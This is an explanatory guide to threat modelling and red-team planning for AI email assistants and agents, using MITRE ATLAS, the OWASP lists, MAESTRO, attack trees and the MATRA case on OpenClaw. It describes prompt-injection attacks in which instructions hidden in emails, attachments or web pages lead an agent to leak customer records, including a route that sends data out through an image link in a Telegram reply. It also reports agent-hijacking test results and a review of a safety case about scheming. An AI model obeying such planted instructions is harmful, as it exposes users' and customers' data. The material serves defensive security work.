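MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Version 2026.07 groups attack techniques under sixteen tactics, which are an attacker's immediate aims, such as reconnaissance, initial access and exfiltration (getting data out). One reconnaissance technique is to read a company's technical blog to learn how it uses AI. Seeing this entry could lead the email company to check what its own engineers have published, which it probably would not have thought to do from the STRIDE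 table.

ATLAS changes quickly. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 release had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with MITRE's industry partners has helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that ATLAS is now released monthly. Each technique also has a maturity label. The blog technique is labelled "Feasible", which means that it has worked in a research or academic setting. The other labels, "Demonstrated" and "Realized", indicate stronger evidence.

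*MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an assessment by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, values the ATLAS catalogue mainly as a shared vocabulary. Thoughtworks has found that teams without one overlook risks or treat them as a formality. ATLAS describes adversaries, so it is less useful for harm that nobody intended, such as the wrong contract in a reply. For the ordinary computing steps in an attack, such as stealing a password, MITRE has a larger catalogue called ATT&CK. Version 20 of ATT&CK, from October 2026, adds some AI-related techniques of its own, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

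#### The OWASP lists

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, has two relevant lists of ten risks. The third version of its list for applications built on language models came out in August 2026. SC Media reports that prompt injection ranks first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs. The remaining seven are supply chain risks, poisoned data and models, unbounded consumption (use without limits on volume or cost), misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form many systems use to store text for searching), and careless handling of the model's output.

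The list for agents dates from December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, set out its ten entries, most of them with a real incident attached:

1. Agent goal hijack, as in EchoLeak, where hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data.
2. Tool misuse.
3. Identity and privilege abuse.
4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities, such as a poisoned component that an agent loads while running.
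5. Unexpected code execution.
6. Memory and context poisoning, which can change an agent's behaviour long after the attack.
7. Insecure communication between agents.
8. Cascading failures.
9. Human-agent trust exploitation, where a polished explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful.
10. Rogue agents.

The first and ninth entries together describe the attack on the email assistant almost exactly. The last entry covers misaligned and self-directed behaviour, so the list extends beyond deliberate attacks. But a list of ten can only cover broad classes, so a company still has to work out what "tool misuse" would mean for its own tools.

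#### MAESTRO

MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) is a framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Ken Huang designed it for AI agents and describes it in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (2025). The user divides the system into layers, looks for threats in each, and then looks for threats that cross layers. The original version had seven layers, from the foundation model and its data up to the agents' wider ecosystem. The Cloud Security Alliance says version 2.0 has ten layers in three operational domains, with governance, safety, monitoring and identity management cutting across them.

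Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride* applied the seven-layer version to a flight-booking agent with access to outside vendors, an internal approval process and employees' data, and found that the method worked well. Its threat for the model layer is that the agent has too little computing power to meet demand, which is denial of service in STRIDE. In cases like this, MAESTRO helps the team decide where to look more than it adds a new kind of threat.

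Working through the framework's ten layers is a lot of effort for an assistant that only drafts emails, and even enthusiasts admit that people struggle to put the framework into practice. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, call it an excellent conceptual map but complain that companies deploy agents without matching threat models.

| Method | Current version | Choose it when | Main gap |
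|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Six categories, from 1999 | You have a diagram and need a systematic first search | Harm without a security breach |
| Attack trees | No versions | You know which harm matters and want to see how it could happen | Routes the writer didn't think of |
| MITRE ATLAS | 2026.07 | You need specific techniques, for example to brief a red team | Accidents |
| OWASP lists | August 2026 (language models), December 2025 (agents) | You have little time or want to check an existing list | Detail about your own system |
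| MAESTRO | 2.0 | Several agents, tools and suppliers interact | Small systems, where it is too much work |

The email company could reasonably use STRIDE on its diagram, check the result against OWASP's list for agents, and draw an attack tree only for the theft of the contract. It would need ATLAS once it had a red team to brief. It can probably do without MAESTRO because it has only one assistant.

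### Why ranking should wait

Teams are often tempted to rank threats while they are still looking for them. Shostack reports that participants at a recent National Academies meeting on securing AI systems repeatedly stressed the need to focus on high-priority threats. He calls this worrying and quite possibly dangerous. The "priorities" may just be the threats that came to mind first. People may stop searching once they have found a few serious problems, or enough work to fill the budget for fixes. They may also misjudge a threat's likelihood or harm without writing the judgement down, so nobody goes back to it.

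His remedy is to keep "what can go wrong" separate from "what are we going to do about it", and to rank threats only when answering the second question. He also wants teams to state which ranking scheme they use, because priorities depend on whose harm counts. For example, much academic work on language models has concentrated on model theft, which matters a great deal to the companies that build them. Everyone else may be more concerned about a model that helps someone plan a mass shooting.

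A team can decide in advance when to stop searching for threats and start ranking them, since the search will never be complete. The email company might agree to ask all six STRIDE questions at every box and arrow, read through one OWASP list, and then rank whatever it has found. It shouldn't stop early just because it has found a few alarming threats. Filtering ATLAS to show only "Realized" techniques is also risky during the search, because it hides techniques that attackers may try next.

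### Attack-tree arithmetic

In the email company's attack tree, the top node is "the outsider obtains the contract". Below it is an AND node, which means that every step under it has to succeed:

| Step | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|
| The email reaches the assistant | 0.9 |
| The model obeys the planted instruction and puts the contract in the draft | 0.05 |
| The employee sends the draft without noticing | 0.02 |

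If the steps are independent, their probabilities multiply, so each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0009, or about one in 1,100. If the outsider makes 50 independent attempts in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0009)^50 ≈ 0.044, or about 4.4%.

An OR node succeeds if any one of the steps under it succeeds. Suppose the outsider could also phone an employee, pose as the customer's lawyer and ask for a copy, with a 0.002 probability of success. An outsider who tries both methods once succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0009)(1 − 0.002), or about 0.0029. Switching off the assistant would only reduce this to 0.002, because the phone call is the method more likely to succeed.

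The steps in an attempt may not be independent, since an attacker who is skilled enough to fool the model may also know how to make the draft look normal. The 0.02 should therefore be the chance that an employee misses a bad draft given that the model has just written one for this attacker. If employees missed one in five such drafts instead of one in fifty, the annual figure would rise from 4.4% to about 36%.

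Repeated attempts aren't independent either. The 0.05 could be the chance that the outsider has found a wording that always works, with any other wording always failing, rather than the chance that the model obeys any given email. The chance of at least one leak in 50 attempts then falls to about 3%. The expected number of leaks stays the same, so if the contract leaks at all, the chance that it leaks more than once rises from about 2% to about 38%. An attacker who learns from each failure would push the chance of at least one leak back up.

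A tree with numbers is therefore most useful for seeing which number matters most. Here, the company should worry much more about whether employees really catch 98% of bad drafts than about whether its spam filter stops 10% or 15% of emails.

### Where the numbers come from

Companies would like to base such figures on records of past incidents, but OWASP's experience shows how hard this is. When it announced its new list for language model applications, OWASP (2026) said it had tested experts' opinions against thousands of real incidents. Cyber Security News puts the number of incidents at 7,714, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Practitioners' votes made up about 75% of the final ranking and the incidents about 25%.

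Prompt injection ranked first in OWASP's top ten, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the list on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to prevent prompt injection, so fewer clean examples reach public databases. That is plausible, but the same gap would appear if practitioners overestimated the danger, and we can't tell from the incident counts which explanation is right. OWASP found that opinion and incidents agreed much more closely on sensitive information disclosure, so that risk's ranking has firmer support.

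A low count of public incidents is therefore a poor reason for the email company to put a small number in the tree. Its own mail logs or a short test of its assistant would be better evidence. Until it has either, it should label the 0.05 as a guess.

The company also needs to estimate harm. If it thinks a leaked contract would cost it £200,000, the expected loss from the planted instruction is about 4.4% of that, or £8,800 a year. The accidental threat is that the assistant puts the wrong contract in a reply. Suppose employees send 10,000 replies a year, one in every 20,000 contains this mistake, and each mistake costs £5,000 because most recipients are honest. The expected loss is then £2,500 a year. The accident is more likely, with about a 39% chance of happening at least once in a year, but the planted instruction has the larger expected loss, so the company has to say which measure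 it is using to rank threats.

### MATRA: a full procedure applied to OpenClaw

Many companies can't defend figures as precise as 0.05. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-stage method that uses the ratings "low", "moderate" and "high" instead.

1. *System analysis.* The analyst collects design documents, source code and settings, then draws a data flow diagram and lists the assets.
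2. *Impact assessment.* The analyst keeps only those threat actors that have a credible motive and a way in. The system's owner then rates how badly the business would suffer if each actor compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of each asset. The results become "impact scenarios", such as the theft of customers' data from a particular database.
3. *Attack trees.* Each scenario goes at the top of a tree. Below it are the objectives that must all succeed, then the techniques that could achieve each objective, which the analyst takes from catalogues such as ATLAS and the OWASP lists. At the bottom are the specific routes through this system, such as an instruction in a support email.
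4. *Risk scoring.* For each route, the analyst compares the attacker's skill with the skill required, then considers how likely the route is to work against existing defences. A lookup table combines the two. For accidents, the analyst rates how likely the mistake is to happen by itself.

To score a whole tree, MATRA takes the highest rating among the routes to each objective, because an attacker will choose the easiest route. It then takes the lowest rating among the objectives, because the attacker must achieve all of them. MATRA rates likelihood and harm from 1 to 3 each and multiplies them to get a risk score from 1 to 9.

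These rules avoid assuming independence, but they can misjudge risk in opposite directions. Taking the lowest rating at an AND node can overstate the risk but never understate it, because the chance that several things all happen can't exceed the chance of the least likely one. Taking the highest rating at an OR node can understate the risk, because five moderate routes are more dangerous than one. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring may underestimate risk when several moderate routes interact, and advise analysts to look at the full set of routes as well as the easiest.

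#### The case

MATRA was applied to OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that can run commands, browse the web, send messages and remember past conversations. In the scenario, a solo developer runs an online booking service and uses OpenClaw on a work computer. The developer instructs it through the messaging app Telegram, and it also reads and answers customers' support emails. It can query the live database of all customers, bookings and invoices. OpenClaw's sandbox, which isolates the commands the agent runs, is off by default.

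The analysis produced seven assets and nine impact scenarios, eight of them with high impact. The four threat actors were a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and accidents. The paper works through three scenarios in detail:

| Scenario | Cause | Default score | Score with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of customers' records | A malicious customer's email | 9 | 9 with a sandbox; 3 after adding an email allow-list and output sanitising |
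| Failure of the booking service | A competitor's instruction on a web page | 9 | 3 with limits on database queries |
| Corruption of booking records | The agent's own mistake | 6 | 3 with read-only access to the database |

In the theft, the customer hides instructions in an attachment to a support email. The agent follows them, looks up other customers' records and sends them out. A sandbox without network access stops the agent from sending the records with a command. But its messaging tool runs outside the sandbox, so the agent can still email them. It can also put them into the web address of an image in its Telegram reply. Telegram fetches the image without anyone clicking on it, which sends the records to the attacker's server.

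To bring the score down to 3, the developer also has to restrict which addresses the agent can email (the allow-list) and strip suspicious links from its replies (output sanitising). The chance of a successful injection stays high throughout because the agent has to read customers' emails to do its job.

In the second scenario, the developer asks the agent to research a web page that contains an instruction to run an enormous database query. The query uses up the database's capacity, and the booking service stops for everyone. A time limit on queries, a check on the resources they are estimated to need, and a cap on connections address this.

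The third scenario has no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old, but the agent's command leaves out the "unpaid" condition. It cancels paid bookings too, customers receive cancellation notices, and the payment system tries to issue refunds. Read-only access prevents this, but it also prevents the agent from doing what the developer asked. The paper's alternative, having a person confirm each change before it becomes permanent, would suit this developer better.

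#### How much the scores show

The scores only rank risks, so the drop from 9 to 3 doesn't mean that two-thirds of the risk has gone. When harm is high, 3 is also the lowest score that reducing likelihood can produce. All three scenarios reached it, so MATRA can't show which of the three sets of controls works best.

The abstract gives network sandboxing as an example of a control that reduces risk, but the sandbox alone lowered none of the three scores. The scores are based on the easiest route, so they don't fall until every easy route is closed. The sandbox did close one route for stealing data, and the later drop to 3 depends on that route staying closed.

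More importantly, these numbers are expert judgements about one imagined deployment with one agent, and nobody attacked OpenClaw to obtain them. Van hamme and colleagues suggest that results from red-teaming benchmarks or operational logs could improve the numbers. They also note that a tree can only contain what the analyst knows about or the catalogues list. The case's strength is its detail about where each tool runs. That detail let the analysts spot that email would escape the sandbox, which an engineer can check in a few minutes.

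MATRA is also in tension with Shostack's warning. It discards threat actors without a credible motive before anyone has listed threats, and it recommends building trees for the most serious impacts to keep the work manageable. This seems a fair compromise for a solo developer who writes down what they left out. The insistence on including accidents also helps, because an analysis limited to people with motives would have missed the cancelled bookings.

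### Choosing mitigations

Each step in an attack tree is a place to intervene. The email company has at least four options against the planted instruction:

- *Filter incoming email for hidden instructions.* If this halved the 0.05, the annual chance of a leak would fall from 4.4% to about 2.2%, at least until attackers learned to avoid the filter.
- *Warn employees when a draft quotes a confidential document.* This acts on the most uncertain number in the tree, but people who see many false warnings tend to click through them.
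- *Restrict who can receive email.* This helped in the OpenClaw case. It would do little here, because the contract goes back to a person whom the employee already intended to answer.
- *Remove confidential contracts from the documents that the assistant can search.* The planted instruction then has nothing to fetch. Employees would have to look up contract terms themselves.

The last option is probably the best. It agrees with OWASP's advice to assume, when designing a system, that someone will eventually fool the model, and to limit what the model can do and where its output can go. Van hamme and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their trees.

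It also helps to look for a step that many attacks share. MITRE (2026) did this for OpenClaw by mapping attackers' behaviour to ATLAS techniques and identifying the "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. In the email assistant, access to the shared documents is one such step. Restricting it would block the outsider's planted instruction, stop the wrong contract from being included by accident, and make it harder for the departing salesperson to collect contracts through the assistant.

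The outsider can still telephone. If each call has a 0.2% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 50 independent calls succeeds is about 9.5%, more than twice the original risk from the assistant. Someone with the authority to accept risk has to accept this part of the residual risk or pay for staff training.

### Recording the assumptions

The last step is to write down what the analysis takes for granted. Each assumption needs an owner, who is responsible for knowing whether it is still true, and the date when someone last checked it. The company's record might begin like this:

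| Assumption | Basis | Owner | Last checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant cannot send email | An engineer inspected its permissions | IT manager | 1 October 2026 |
| The assistant cannot search confidential contracts | An engineer searched for three and found none | IT manager | 1 October 2026 |
| The model obeys 5% of planted instructions | Guess | Security lead | Never |
| Employees send 2% of bad drafts unnoticed | Guess | Head of sales | Never |
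| The outsider makes about 50 attempts a year, each independent of the others | Guess, with independence assumed for convenience | Security lead | Never |

The record should also list the threats the team found but decided not to address, with the reason for each. Otherwise a later reader won't know whether the team considered the telephone call and accepted the risk, or never thought of it.

The entries marked "Never" are the most useful to a red team. Testers could give the assistant access to a dummy contract, send it a few hundred planted instructions, and count how many it obeys. Measuring the 2% would take more care, because employees who know about the test will read their drafts more closely than usual.

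## Deciding when a threat model must be revised

A threat model goes out of date when one of its assumptions stops being true. Every assumption in the email company's record has an owner, but the owner still has to hear about any change that affects it, and a new permission can look harmless to the people who request it.

### The email assistant's second version

Suppose the sales staff get tired of approving replies, and the company lets the assistant send email itself. The model, the documents and the outsider are the same. The last step of the attack tree used to depend on an employee missing a bad draft. It now depends on whether the outgoing mail filter stops the message, and the company guesses that 80% of such messages would get through.

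| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| The email reaches the assistant | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The model obeys and puts the contract in its reply | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The reply goes out | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| Each attempt succeeds | 0.0009 | 0.036 |
| At least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds | 4.4% | 84% |

The last figure is 1 − (1 − 0.036)^50. A red team that tested only the model would find the same 5% before and after the change.

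The new permission also makes other assumptions more important, such as the assumption that attempts are independent, which hardly mattered in the first version. The 84% depends on it. If the 0.05 is instead the chance that the outsider has found a wording that always works, the annual risk rises only from about 3% to 5%, although an outsider with such a wording would succeed about 36 times a year.

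Both calculations also assume that the assistant can still find the contract. According to the company's record, the assistant can't search confidential contracts, but this is based on an engineer's search for three of them. If the assistant can find a fourth that the engineer didn't search for, that contract could now reach the outsider without passing through an employee.

### New attacks on the same agent

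Test results can also become outdated even if the system has not changed. A January 2025 *Technical Blog* from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, demonstrates this with tests of agent hijacking, CAISI's term for a form of indirect prompt injection. The tests used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces in which an agent encounters planted instructions while doing an ordinary task. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than the previous version.

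The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the tasks in a simulated office, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, messaging and banking environments, which they were not designed for.

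A company that had put 0.11 in its attack tree would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about seven. The 11% was a fair measure of how often old attacks worked, but the company needed to know how often someone who had studied its agent could succeed.

CAISI also repeated five malicious tasks 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every task had a 57% chance on each independent try, at least one of 25 tries would almost always succeed, so at least some of the tasks must have remained hard despite repeated tries. A company that used the average in its own attack tree could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate an attack's chance of success.

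About a year later, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reported on more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 people to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, but each faced about 19,000 attempts on average, and success rates differed sharply between models. The finding about which attacks transfer between models is more useful for deciding when to revise a threat model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. If someone publishes an attack on a robust model, companies using less robust models should probably assume that it works on theirs until they have tested it.

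### New versions of the same model

A new version of a model may be safer or less safe than the old one. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) ran the same 40 scenarios on older and newer models from nine product families. The measured violation rate fell in five families and rose in four. The largest increases were 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, and both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero.

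Even a small model update can require a revised threat model. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that robustness improved markedly from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but that most of this gain was lost in the point release, Fable 5.1. The three models also had different weak spots. The study concludes that an adversarial evaluation applies to one version and one category of harm, and that operators shouldn't assume its results still hold after even a point upgrade.

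*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used software that evolves attacks against each model in turn. The attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time against Google's Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4. With only three runs per model, the study treats this pattern as directional rather than statistically significant. Attacks that worked on one generation worked on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. A company that upgraded to Gemma 3 and reran its old attacks would have seen few of them succeed, even though Gemma 3 was the most vulnerable of the three models to attacks evolved against it.

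This seems to conflict with CAISI's finding that some attacks transfer widely. The results probably differ because the competition produced families of "universal" attacks, while the Gemma software tailored its attacks to each model. Rerunning old attacks after an upgrade is still worthwhile, but the company also needs new ones.

There is also good evidence that newer models are generally safer. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found lower success rates overall in newer models. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research, found that recent reasoning models were much more robust, though advanced attacks spread over several messages still succeeded more than half the time. A company that upgrades regularly will probably become safer over several years, but this long-term trend can hide setbacks and doesn't show whether the next upgrade will help.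 For example, *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of the security of code that models write, found that in three model families the gap between working code and secure code widened in the middle version before narrowing in the newest.

### Events that should reopen the model

A revision trigger is an event, agreed in advance, that requires the threat model's owner to revise it. Agreeing in advance helps because the person who wants a new feature is rarely the best judge of whether it needs a review.

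| Revision trigger | What it reopens | In the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A replaced model | Every probability that depends on the model's behaviour | The 5% of planted instructions that the model obeys |
| A changed system prompt (the owner's standing instructions to the model) | Mitigations that rely on those instructions | Someone deletes the line that forbids quoting contract prices |
| A new tool or permission | The diagram, its trust boundaries and every step after the model's decision | The assistant may send email |
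| Memory | Data stores, and the assumption that an attack ends with the conversation | An email read in March affects replies in June |
| A new data source | Who can plant instructions, and what there is to steal | The assistant starts reading customers' websites |
| A new user group | Threat actors and assets | The personnel department starts using the assistant |
| A newly published attack | The list of threats, and estimates of the skill an attacker needs | Researchers show how to hide instructions in calendar invitations |
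| An incident, at the company or elsewhere | The step that failed, and every branch that relies on the same mitigation | A customer receives another customer's price list |
| Unusual telemetry (the system's record of its own activity) | Nothing until someone explains it, then whichever assumption it contradicts | The assistant opens ten documents to answer a one-line email |

The risk of adding memory to an agent is easy to underestimate because the change may look like a convenience. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who inserts a false medical record into an agent's long-term memory. When a doctor later asks for a dose, the agent reasons correctly from the false record and makes a dangerous recommendation, although nothing in the doctor's conversation looks like an attack.

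A replaced model is the hardest trigger to notice because suppliers may update a model without announcing it, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out. The email company could ask its supplier to announce new versions. It could also ask the assistant the same few dozen questions every night and investigate if the answers suddenly change.

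### Review dates and event triggers

Fixed review dates are easy to schedule, but they can leave a dangerous change in place for months. If the email company reviewed its threat model once a year, a change made on a random date would wait six months on average. If attackers made 25 independent attempts in that time, each with a 0.036 chance of success, the contract would have about a 60% chance of leaking before the review. Quarterly reviews would cut the average wait to about six weeks and the probability to about 20%. Even that is too slow for a change the company makes deliberately, so it should revise the threat model before it switches on a new permission.

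Event triggers fail when nobody recognises or reports the event. Attackers can improve gradually, and staff can come to trust the assistant more each month, without any single event that would prompt a revision. A periodic review gives someone a reason to check for these changes.

It is sensible to combine scheduled reviews with reviews triggered by events, as *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends to the US Department of Defense. The framework requires reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever someone identifies an unanticipated risk. Each project sets its own interval. The email company might choose six months, unless a law or a published safety framework sets a stricter duty.

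### How much to revise

Revising only the branches of an attack tree that a change affects takes less work than a complete review. If every edit to the system prompt led to a complete review, staff would soon stop reporting edits. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes ReASSURE, a similar method for autonomous systems. It identifies which parts of a safety argument an update or a persistent alert affects, then uses cost estimates assigned in advance to decide which evidence to renew first.

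Partial revision only works if the team can tell which branches a change affects. When the assistant gained permission to send email, the obvious edit was to replace 0.02 with 0.8 in the tree for the stolen contract. Two other threats changed as well:

- *Accidents.* The company had estimated that one reply in 20,000 contained the wrong contract, or one such reply every two years. If employees had been catching 98% of these mistakes, the assistant was making about 25 a year. With only the mail filter in the way, about 20 would now reach customers. At £5,000 each, the expected loss rises from £2,500 to £100,000 a year.
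- *Fraudulent email.* An outsider could plant an instruction to write to the company's customers and ask them to pay a different bank account. The messages would come from the company's real address. This threat had no branch in the old tree, because every message needed an employee to send it.

A partial revision is usually enough when a change, such as a better spam filter, only alters the likelihood of a step already in the threat model. If the change adds an arrow to the diagram or brings in a new kind of user, the team should search the diagram for threats again. Replacing the AI model falls between these cases, because the diagram may still be right but every branch that passes through the AI model needs new evidence.

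### Keeping a version record

A version record lets a later reader see what changed, which assumption the change touched and who decided what to do. The email company's might look like this, with illustrative dates:

| Version and date | What changed | Assumption touched | Decision | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1 October 2026 | First threat model | All five | Keep confidential contracts out of the assistant's search | Managing director |
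| 1.1, 12 October 2026 | The supplier replaced the model | "The model obeys 5% of planted instructions" | Keep the guess for now and ask for a test | Security lead |
| 1.1, 20 October 2026 | Sales staff changed the greeting in the system prompt | None | No revision | IT manager |
| 2.0, 2 November 2026 | Sales staff asked to let the assistant send email | "The assistant cannot send email" and "Employees send 2% of bad drafts unnoticed" | Allow it only for replies to the original sender, and only if the assistant has opened no shared document | Managing director |

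The third entry is worth keeping even though it led to no action, because it shows that someone considered the change. In the fourth, the company avoids most of the 84% risk by sending any reply that draws on shared documents back to an employee. Ordinary software outside the model has to enforce both limits, because a model that follows a planted instruction might also break a rule in its own prompt.

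The managing director decides, rather than the head of sales, who wants the feature and would also be judging its risks. Kapusta and colleagues add that a project should settle what a change request must contain, how people review it, and how they check that the running system matches the approved configuration. At the email company, the last check would catch an engineer who approved version 2.0 on paper but gave the assistant unrestricted access to the mail server.

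### Monitoring between tests

In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues argued that red teaming is necessary but "intrinsically episodic and anticipatory". It happens at intervals and covers the attackers and attacks that its planners imagined, while real attackers adapt to the system as it runs. They therefore called for continuous monitoring of the whole application, modelled on how security teams watch ordinary computers for break-ins.

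The proposed monitoring follows a request through eight stages, from the user's message to the delivered answer, and covers fourteen categories of threat. For an agent like the email assistant, useful signals would include:

- the source of each document it retrieves, and a digital fingerprint that reveals whether the text has changed
- who or what writes to its memory
- how many tool calls a single request produces
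- changes to its system prompt that lack a record of approval
- signs that a supplier has altered the model or a tool
- how often an important action goes ahead without the required human approval.

Zhang and colleagues want these signals in one place because filters usually examine one input, output or action at a time. Reading a customer's email, opening a contract and sending a reply are each normal for the assistant, so the theft becomes visible only when someone connects the three.

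This position paper doesn't measure how many attacks such monitoring would catch. The contrast with red teaming is also limited, because most of the proposed signals are designed to detect kinds of attack that somebody has already described. The main advantage of monitoring is that it covers actual users and attackers, including those who do something the red team never tried. However, the company may discover an attack too late to prevent the harm. For example, if the log shows that the assistant sent out a contract yesterday, revising the threat model won't get the contract back.

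#### Costs

False alarms are the most obvious drawback. Suppose the company receives 10,000 ordinary emails a year and 50 malicious ones, and its monitor flags 90% of the malicious emails and 1% of the ordinary ones. The monitor will raise 45 true alarms and 100 false ones, so about two in three alarms will be false. Zhang and colleagues point out that legitimate instructions can look like malicious ones, so making a monitor strict enough to miss fewer attacks also annoys users.

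Checking text for hidden instructions often takes another language model, which slows every reply. The paper suggests running fast, simple checks on everything and using a model only for risky or ambiguous cases. Limited access is harder to solve, because a company that rents a closed model can't see much of what happens inside the supplier's service. The paper can only urge suppliers to give customers more access.

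#### Privacy

The monitoring plan includes storing the raw text of users' messages. The email company would then hold a second copy of its customers' correspondence, and the people who wrote it never agreed to the copying and may not know the assistant exists. Employees might also object to a permanent record of every draft they asked for.

The log would itself be an asset and an attractive target. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists misconfigured logging among the weaknesses of deployed systems and logging abuse among the attacks available to insiders. The departing salesperson from the first threat model might find it easier to copy the log than to question the assistant.

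The company could reduce the problem by storing document names and fingerprints instead of full text, deleting records after a few weeks, and allowing records to be read only by two people together. Each measure makes an investigation harder. An attack that starts with a poisoned memory in March may be untraceable by June if the company deleted March's log. No setting satisfies both needs, so the threat model should record the choice and name the person responsible for it.

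### Dynamic safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. In its own safety case, the email company might claim that outsiders can't obtain confidential contracts through the assistant, and offer the engineer's search as evidence.

In 2024, Cârlan and others proposed dynamic safety cases for advanced AI and demonstrated the approach on a safety case about cyber capabilities. According to Lee and colleagues, the approach links each claim to live measurements, called safety performance indicators, so that software can help revise the case as the system changes. For example, the email company could plant 20 dummy contracts in its files and run a program that queries the assistant for them every night. If the assistant finds one, the program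 marks the claim as doubtful and alerts the claim's owner.

Such a system can detect a change in a number it measures, but it can't detect a claim that nobody wrote down. If the company had tracked only how often the model obeys planted instructions, the indicator would have stayed at 5% on the day the assistant started sending email.

Lee and colleagues turned the idea into a reusable pattern for updates. The system's owner claims that it "remains acceptably safe" after a given change and supports the claim with a formal procedure for making changes, a comparison with the previous version, indicators that stay within preset limits, and a record of who approved the result. Their case study, an AI system that scores bids for government contracts, uses a different pattern, so the update pattern still hasn't been tested in a worked example.

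The comparison in the pattern is statistically weak because it requires only that there be no statistically significant worsening, which is easy to achieve with a small test. If 100 planted instructions fool the old version 5 times and the new one 10 times, the rate has doubled but the difference isn't significant. Another of the paper's patterns has a better rule, which is to decide beforehand how much worsening would be acceptable and then require good evidence that the actual worsening is less than that.

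Later work has concentrated on when a safety case expires. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. DeepMind said the argument also covered the model's "immediate successors" within four months. The six reviewers objected that this limit was informal and not tied to anything measurable. They also pointed out that the argument relied on the model lacking abilities, such as planning and awareness of its situation, that DeepMind would spend those months improving.

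The review recommends that every safety case for an AI system define what triggers its re-evaluation, how operating data will feed back into the risk assessment, and the exact conditions under which the case stops being valid. A threat model can easily include such conditions too. The email company could have written on the first page of its threat model that version 1.0 applied to one named model that was used by sales staff and could not send email, and that the version expired on 1 April 2027 at the latest.

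## Choosing what the red team tests

A threat model usually lists more threats than a red team has time to test, so someone has to choose among them. The test plan sets out which threats the team will test, how the testers will imitate the attacker, and what would count as success.

The email company's threat model already includes a planted instruction, an accidental leak, a departing salesperson, fraudulent messages to customers and a telephone call. Suppose the company can pay one tester for ten days.

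### Starting from the harm

Microsoft's red team, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, recommends starting with a possible real-world harm and working backwards to the ways someone might cause it. Testers who start from a favourite technique are more likely to find failures that don't matter. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to write detailed threat scenarios that name the threat actor, the vulnerability, the technique and the likely impact. These scenarios can then serve as test cases.

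Microsoft's red team chooses what to test by asking what the system can do and where people use it. If a small model can't read encoded text, testing it with encoded instructions wastes time. A model that summarises patients' records deserves more attention than the same model helping someone write fiction. The team also imitates ordinary users, and argues that harmful content is probably worse when such a user comes across it by accident than when an attacker works to produce it.

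The worst harm listed for the email company is the theft of the contract, and working backwards from it leads to the planted instruction. That attack has several steps, and the tester can't study them all equally well.

### Which guess to test first

The sales staff now want the company to lift the limits in version 2.0 and let the assistant send every reply itself. In the attack tree for that arrangement, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.036. A sensitivity calculation varies the three factors one at a time, each across its plausible range.

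| Step | Best guess | Plausible range | Success per attempt | At least one success in 50 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | 0.9 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.032 to 0.04 | 80% to 87% |
| The model obeys | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.3 | 0.0072 to 0.216 | 30% to almost 100% |
| The reply passes the mail filter | 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.95 | 0.0225 to 0.043 | 68% to 89% |

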